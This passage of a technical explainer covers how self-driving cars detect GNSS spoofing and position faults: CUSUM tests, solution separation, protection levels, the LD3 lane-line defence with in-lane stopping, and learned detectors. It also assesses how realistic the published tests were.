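Suppose b is 0.3 m and the threshold is 1.0 m. A lasting disagreement of 0.5 m adds 0.2 m to S at every reading. S reaches 1.0 m at the fifth reading and exceeds the threshold at the sixth, at 1.2 m, which raises the alarm. A lasting disagreement of 0.2 m is smaller than the allowance, so S stays at zero and never raises the alarm. One bad reading of 0.9 m raises S from zero to 0.6 m, but if the next readings disagree by only 0.1 m, S returns to zero after three of them.

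This method can catch the error from the earlier example, in which a badly surveyed reference station shifted GNSS positions by 0.30 m and they still passed the gate. With standard deviations of 0.2 m for GNSS and 0.1 m for map matching, the two positions normally differ by 0.18 m on average, ignoring direction. The survey error raises this to 0.32 m. If b is 0.25 m, S then grows by about 0.07 m per reading and passes 1.0 m after about 15 readings, or three seconds at five GNSS positions a second.

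A higher threshold delays alarms roughly in proportion, but makes false alarms much rarer, because random scatter seldom pushes S up many times in a row. A higher allowance hides any steady error below it, however long the error lasts.

### Leaving out one input at a time

Solution separation compares the normal estimate with others that each leave out one input. If nothing is wrong, the estimates differ only by noise, and the software can calculate how much noise to expect:

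σ²(difference) = σ²(without the input) − σ²(all inputs)

Suppose GNSS puts the car 0.9 m to the right of the lane centre, while map matching and a lane-detecting camera both put it at the centre. The standard deviations are 0.2 m for GNSS and 0.1 m for each of the others. The weighted average of all three is 0.10 m right of centre.

| Input left out | New estimate | Change | Expected standard deviation of the change | Ratio |
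|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS | 0 m | 0.10 m | 0.024 m | 4.2 |
| Map matching | 0.18 m | 0.08 m | 0.060 m | 1.3 |
| Camera | 0.18 m | 0.08 m | 0.060 m | 1.3 |

Only leaving out GNSS produces a change much larger than noise would explain, so GNSS is probably the faulty source. The comparison can identify it only because there are three sources.

The gate would also have rejected a sudden jump of this size. A parallel filter helps more with errors that grow slowly, because it never uses GNSS and so those errors cannot shift its estimate. In a system like Apollo's, the map matcher would also need to start its search from the GNSS-free estimate, or the GNSS error could re-enter through the matcher.

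Running a complete filter for every possible fault takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues consider faults in each satellite, in each whole constellation, and in every pair of these. To get the estimate without the suspect data, they adjust the full solution, which took 65% less time than calculating it directly. But this shortcut removes only the latest measurements, so it lacks the main advantage of a separate filter.

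### Protection levels and alert limits

Any test with a threshold lets some errors through. Aviation therefore uses protection levels, error bounds that also allow for faults the test has missed. In simplified form, the protection level PL is the distance at which

2Q((PL − c₀)/σ₀) + Σ pₘ Q((PL − Tₘ − cₘ)/σₘ) = permitted risk

Q(x) is the chance that a value from a bell curve lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. The first term covers the case with no fault. The sum covers each possible fault m, which has probability pₘ and could have moved the estimate by up to the detection threshold Tₘ without an alarm. The estimate's standard deviation is σ₀ with all inputs and σₘ without the faulty one. The terms c₀ and cₘ allow for small steady offsets.

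Suppose a car's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.10 m with all inputs and 0.15 m without GNSS. The chance of a GNSS fault is one in 10,000, the permitted risk is one in a hundred million, the detection threshold is 0.40 m and the offset allowance is 0.05 m. The first term is negligible, so Q must be one in 10,000, which corresponds to 3.72 standard deviations. The protection level is 0.40 + 0.05 + 3.72 × 0.15 = 1.01 m. This is well above the 0.57 m that Reid and colleagues allow on freeways, even though the position is usually accurate to 20 cm.

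Lowering the threshold would reduce the protection level but cause more false alarms. At ten independent tests a second, a threshold of 0.40 m would already give a false alarm about every five minutes. A threshold of 0.56 m would give one about every two days of continuous driving but raise the protection level to 1.17 m.

The vehicle compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error allowed for its current task. When the protection level exceeds this limit, the position may still be accurate, but it no longer meets the required level of safety. Hu and colleagues used an alert limit of 15 m, which is far too loose for lane keeping. With that limit, their horizontal position was usable 88% of the time on their longer Hong Kong drive and 21% of the time among tall buildings.

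Their tests also show how a protection level can bound the position error when a fault goes undetected. In one case, they added errors to two satellites' measurements, and the relevant detection test reached 97% of its threshold without raising an alarm. The horizontal position error was 9.6 m, within the protection level of 14.1 m. In another case, errors in several GPS satellites triggered an alarm after six seconds.

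### Comparing GNSS with the car's motion

False satellite signals do not affect an IMU, so the motion it measures can contradict a false GNSS position. In a Kalman filter, this contradiction appears in the innovations. According to *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of defences for smartphones, the most developed inertial method for phones uses the innovations to detect spoofing. Another method compares the average GNSS and inertial values over a chosen period. The survey notes that the innovation method assumes that the two sources agree closely when nobody is spoofing. In a city, reflected signals can break this assumption.

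The IMU's own drift also limits the check. With the accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² from the earlier example, the IMU cannot reliably reveal a GNSS error of less than half a metre over ten seconds, even if the error exceeds the margin on a local street. It also cannot reveal an offset that has stopped growing.

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* cites a 2024 inertial monitor by Kujur and colleagues that can detect slow deviations of only centimetres by accumulating small discrepancies.

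Other detectors predict the vehicle's motion from the steering and throttle commands. SAVIOR, designed for drones and small ground robots, does this with a model of the vehicle's physics. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) adapted it to cars and found that it did only slightly better than random guessing. On one local route with many bends, the motion model was off by an average of 1.08 m after one second. Such a model can still protect a drone against a 50 m error, but a car's margin for error is far smaller.

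### LD3: checking the car's place in its lane

Shen, Luo and colleagues instead proposed LD3, a defence that compares the fused position with the lane lines a camera detects. It calculates the car's distance from the lane centre once from the fused position and the map, and once from the camera, then applies CUSUM to the difference. The lane detector came from openpilot and ran about 20 times a second.

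LD3 checks the fused position rather than the raw GNSS position, which is often noisy even when nothing is wrong and would cause more false alarms. The camera is also a largely separate source of evidence, because the researchers found that LiDAR matchers of the kinds used in Apollo and Autoware made very little use of lane markings.

For the main test, the team replayed recordings from the KAIST driving dataset and applied the 2020 attack on Apollo's filter from many different starting points. This gave 562 attack traces on local roads and highways, including 170 with snow on the road. Without the defence, the attack succeeded in more than 98% of them. LD3 detected all 562 attacks before the modelled car touched a lane line, and it raised no false alarms in the corresponding normal driving.

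The perfect score is less conclusive than it appears. All 562 traces came from four recordings, so many of them overlap. The researchers also used the same traces to choose the alarm settings, and left out stretches without lane markings. In normal driving the two distances never differed by more than 0.6 m, so the researchers could set the allowance just above that. Another route or camera might produce larger differences.

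Their camera model may also have made detection look earlier than it would be on the road. They shifted the fused position one way and the camera's reading the other way by the same amount, so the disagreement was twice the position error. In a real car, the disagreement is only as large as the position error, because the steering keeps the fused position near the lane centre. Tests in which the car steers by the false position therefore give better evidence.

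A separate test used about 25 km of night driving, split into 98 attacked and 98 normal segments. LD3 again detected every attack without a false alarm. The recording device had no LiDAR, so the team could not run Apollo's filter and added position errors from an earlier attack instead.

### Stopping in the lane

A driverless car cannot hand control to a human after an alarm. Pulling over requires an accurate position, which the car has lost. LD3 therefore brakes at 4 m/s² and tries to stop in the current lane. In the highway traces, the average speed at the alarm was 27.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes about 7 seconds and 93 m.

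The car still has to steer over that distance. LD3 does not simply switch to the camera, because lane detection could be the false source. It combines the fused position and the camera in a small Kalman filter that gives less weight to whichever source has recently placed the car further from the lane centre. Let A_f and A_c be the sums of those distances over a recent period according to the fused position and the camera. The uncertainties that LD3 assigns to them are

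R_f = λ√(A_f/A_c) + (1 − λ)P_f

R_c = λ√(A_c/A_f) + (1 − λ)P_c

P_f and P_c are the two sources' reported uncertainties, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1 and A_f is four times A_c, then R_f is 2 and R_c is 0.5, so the camera gets four times the weight of the fused position. A false source that stays near the lane centre could avoid much of this penalty, but it would also pull the car less.

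In the recorded traces, the car always stopped within its lane, though it briefly crossed a lane line in four of the 562 cases, all on highways. Stopping safely depended on the penalty as much as on detecting the attack. The researchers also tested plain braking, in which the car detected the attack but kept steering by the fused position. On one highway recording, over 75% of those cases still ended with an error large enough to take the car off the road.

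The team then ran Apollo in a simulator, where the car steered in response to the false position. They ran each setting ten times, and the table gives the car's largest distance from the lane centre, averaged over those runs.

| Simulated road | Distance at which the car touches the lane line | LD3 | Plain braking | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, low speed | 0.83 m | 0.47 m | 1.69 m | 7.94 m |
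| Single lane, high speed | 0.83 m | 0.69 m | 1.64 m | 7.93 m |
| San Francisco, straight | 1.00 m | 0.67 m | 1.02 m | 1.84 m |
| San Francisco, curve | 0.75 m | 0.43 m | 0.90 m | 0.97 m |

With LD3, the car stopped in its lane every time, though on the high-speed road it came within 14 cm of the line on average. With plain braking, it stopped across a line or hit a kerb or lane divider. The researchers added the error to the true position supplied by the simulator, so the test did not run Apollo's own fusion filter.

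Finally, they tested LD3 on a vehicle 2.7 m long and 1.5 m wide, running Autoware in a 3.5 m lane marked out in a parking lot. At 2 and 4 m/s, LD3 stopped it within 0.1 m of the lane centre on average, over three runs at each speed. Without LD3, the vehicle kept veering away until someone pressed the emergency stop. The team again added the false position in software, and they calculated the lane position from the map and the unaltered position because Autoware's lane detector could not give distances. The test therefore supports the stopping method at low speed, but it does not show whether a camera would have detected the deviation.

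### What LD3 cannot catch

LD3 turns itself off where the map shows no lane markings, such as at junctions. Shen, Luo and colleagues consider this a small gap because only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts in the recordings reached their goal on unmarked road. The share might differ in a city with more unmarked streets, or for another attack, since those attempts used one designed before the defence existed. Worn or covered markings create the same gap, and the map doesn't show where this happens.

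With the study's settings, a position error could also reach about 0.7 m, roughly the distance to the lane line, without triggering the alarm. The researchers calculate that it could reach 1.29 m if the lane detector made an unusually large error at the same time, just under the 1.3 m needed to leave the local roads in their recordings. LD3 also checks only the sideways position, so it would miss errors along the road.

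Earlier studies have fooled lane detection with patterns on the road surface. In the extended version of the study, LD3 still stopped the car safely when lane detection was the only false source. If both sources are false, they may agree, and the comparison fails. Shen, Luo and colleagues consider such an attack hard to coordinate but leave it as an open problem. They also point out that LD3 responds only after the position has moved, so an earlier alarm would be better.

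### Detectors that learn from driving data

Other researchers train software on recorded driving instead of setting every rule by hand. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection*, from 2026, uses models that process images and text together. Each model receives up to 12 camera frames from the last four seconds and a sentence describing how the car's speed, acceleration and turn rate have changed. It then classifies the car as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopped, and the software compares this classification with the movement implied by GNSS.

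The researchers trained two models on driving in Tokyo and tested them in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, where people drive on the other side of the road. Before training, the models identified 23% and 32% of movements correctly. Afterwards, both identified 95% correctly, which is good evidence that what they had learned about movement carried over to a different country and camera.

The evidence on spoofing is more limited. Both models caught all ten false turns and all 20 cases in which GNSS showed a stationary car as moving. When GNSS showed a moving car as stationary, one model caught 56 of 60 cases and the other 53. The team produced these cases by editing recorded coordinates, and excluded slow drifts that leave the type of movement unchanged. The method would therefore miss an offset that moves the car half a metre within its lane.

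To detect false motion, the software first compares the GNSS speed with the car's own speed measurement and runs the model only if they disagree. Overall, it needed the model for 14% of the time windows, which cut the average processing time to about 70 milliseconds per window.

Other detectors track the disagreement between GNSS and the car's motion over time. Two studies from August and September 2026 used the AV-GPS dataset, which contains recordings from a test vehicle in normal driving and under practical GPS spoofing. *GPS-IDS* (Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues, 2024) had released the dataset together with a detector based on vehicle physics.

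In the September study *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) gave a neural network the current disagreement, its rate of change and a running total similar to CUSUM. On test data from the first dataset, the system flagged 85% of the spoofed samples. After they removed the running total and retrained the system, it flagged only 12%, missed half of the spoofing events and took 166 seconds to detect the rest. The network had apparently not learned to accumulate evidence well enough by itself.

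The August study, *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, is by the same team and uses a related network. Neither system kept false alarms low on all the data. The table shows the share of normal samples or time windows that each system flagged as spoofed.

| System | First dataset, test part | New location | One continuous drive |
|---|---|---|---|
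| *Evidence Modeling* | 0.3% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| *Evidence Encoding* | 0.9% | 12.6% | 3.2% |

The second system missed almost no spoofed windows at the new location, where trees partly blocked the sky, but it flagged about one normal window in eight. Four more conventional networks missed almost as few, and three of them raised fewer false alarms, the best flagging 9.0% of normal windows. The first system missed one spoofing event at that location. On the continuous drive, it raised two false alarms, while a simpler detector based on an extended Kalman filter raised none. Both detected the two spoofing events, the simpler detector in 25.5 seconds on average and the first system in 35.

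### How realistic the tests were

Researchers rarely get to test detectors against live false signals in a moving car. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) explains that they have little field data because laws prohibit transmitting in satellite bands. An exception is Jammertest, an annual event in Bleik, Norway, where the organizers transmit false signals under controlled conditions.

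| Test | False positions or signals | Did the car steer by them? |
|---|---|---|
| LD3 | Added in software | Yes, in simulation and at up to 4 m/s |
| Vision-language models | Edited into recorded coordinates | No |
| *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025), a learned detector | Simulated on recorded Honda driving data | No |
| The two studies on AV-GPS data | Recorded during practical spoofing | No, the detectors ran on recordings |
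| *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) | Live transmissions at Jammertest | No, the test covered only a receiver |

The last study is the strongest in one respect, because the researchers set their alarm thresholds at Stanford and then tested them in Norway on data they had not used before. None of these tests combined real spoofing signals with a self-driving car that steered by the resulting position and responded to the alarm.

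### False alarms, missed faults and what to do next

Because spoofing is rare, most alarms may be false even if a detector is very good. Suppose someone spoofs one trip in a million, and the detector catches every attack but raises a false alarm on one trip in 10,000. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. If the car always responds by stopping in a live lane, those false alarms could cause more crashes than the attacks would.

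The tests cover too little driving to rule out such rates. A system that raises one false alarm every 1,000 km would rarely raise one in a 25 km test like LD3's night drive, but it would have caused about 320,000 stops over the 200 million miles that Waymo reports.

A missed fault can be worse for the individual car, which may leave the road without braking. Shen, Luo and colleagues consider stopping in the lane much safer than leaving it, if the driver behind keeps a safe distance and speed. That driver may not do so on a fast road or just beyond a bend.

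The car's response can therefore depend on how well it can still determine its position. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a proposal for positioning in road tunnels, describes three states: nominal, when the protection level is within the alert limit and all checks pass; degraded, when the protection level is too high or the sensors provide too little information; and fallback, when the bound is invalid. In the degraded state, a car could slow down or avoid lane changes before resorting to a stop. Under the proposal, a calculated bound should be called a "protection level" only after tests of how often it covers the true error and how quickly it gives a warning.

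If the evidence suggests that GNSS is at fault, the car can also stop using it and keep driving. Autoware already drives without GNSS by default, so this is reasonable where the map is current and the surroundings are distinctive. But the car has to remove the error that GNSS has left in the estimate, for example by switching to a parallel filter that has never used GNSS.

Without map matching, even a short stop is difficult. During a 7-second stop, the accelerometer error mentioned above adds only about 0.25 m of position error. But a heading error of half a degree moves the car 0.8 m sideways over the 93 m it takes to stop, more than the 0.57 m available on a freeway. The car would need lane detection or another outside reference to stay in its lane.

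Where a scan has little to match, some designs do the opposite and rely more on GNSS. *FAST-LIVGO* (2026) describes a system that normally checks satellite data against a prediction from its LiDAR, camera and IMU. When the surroundings don't constrain the position enough, the system skips this comparison and accepts all satellite data that pass a basic consistency check within the receiver. This prevents severe drift when the signals are genuine. However, false signals that are consistent with one another could pass the same check when the car has the least other evidence against them.
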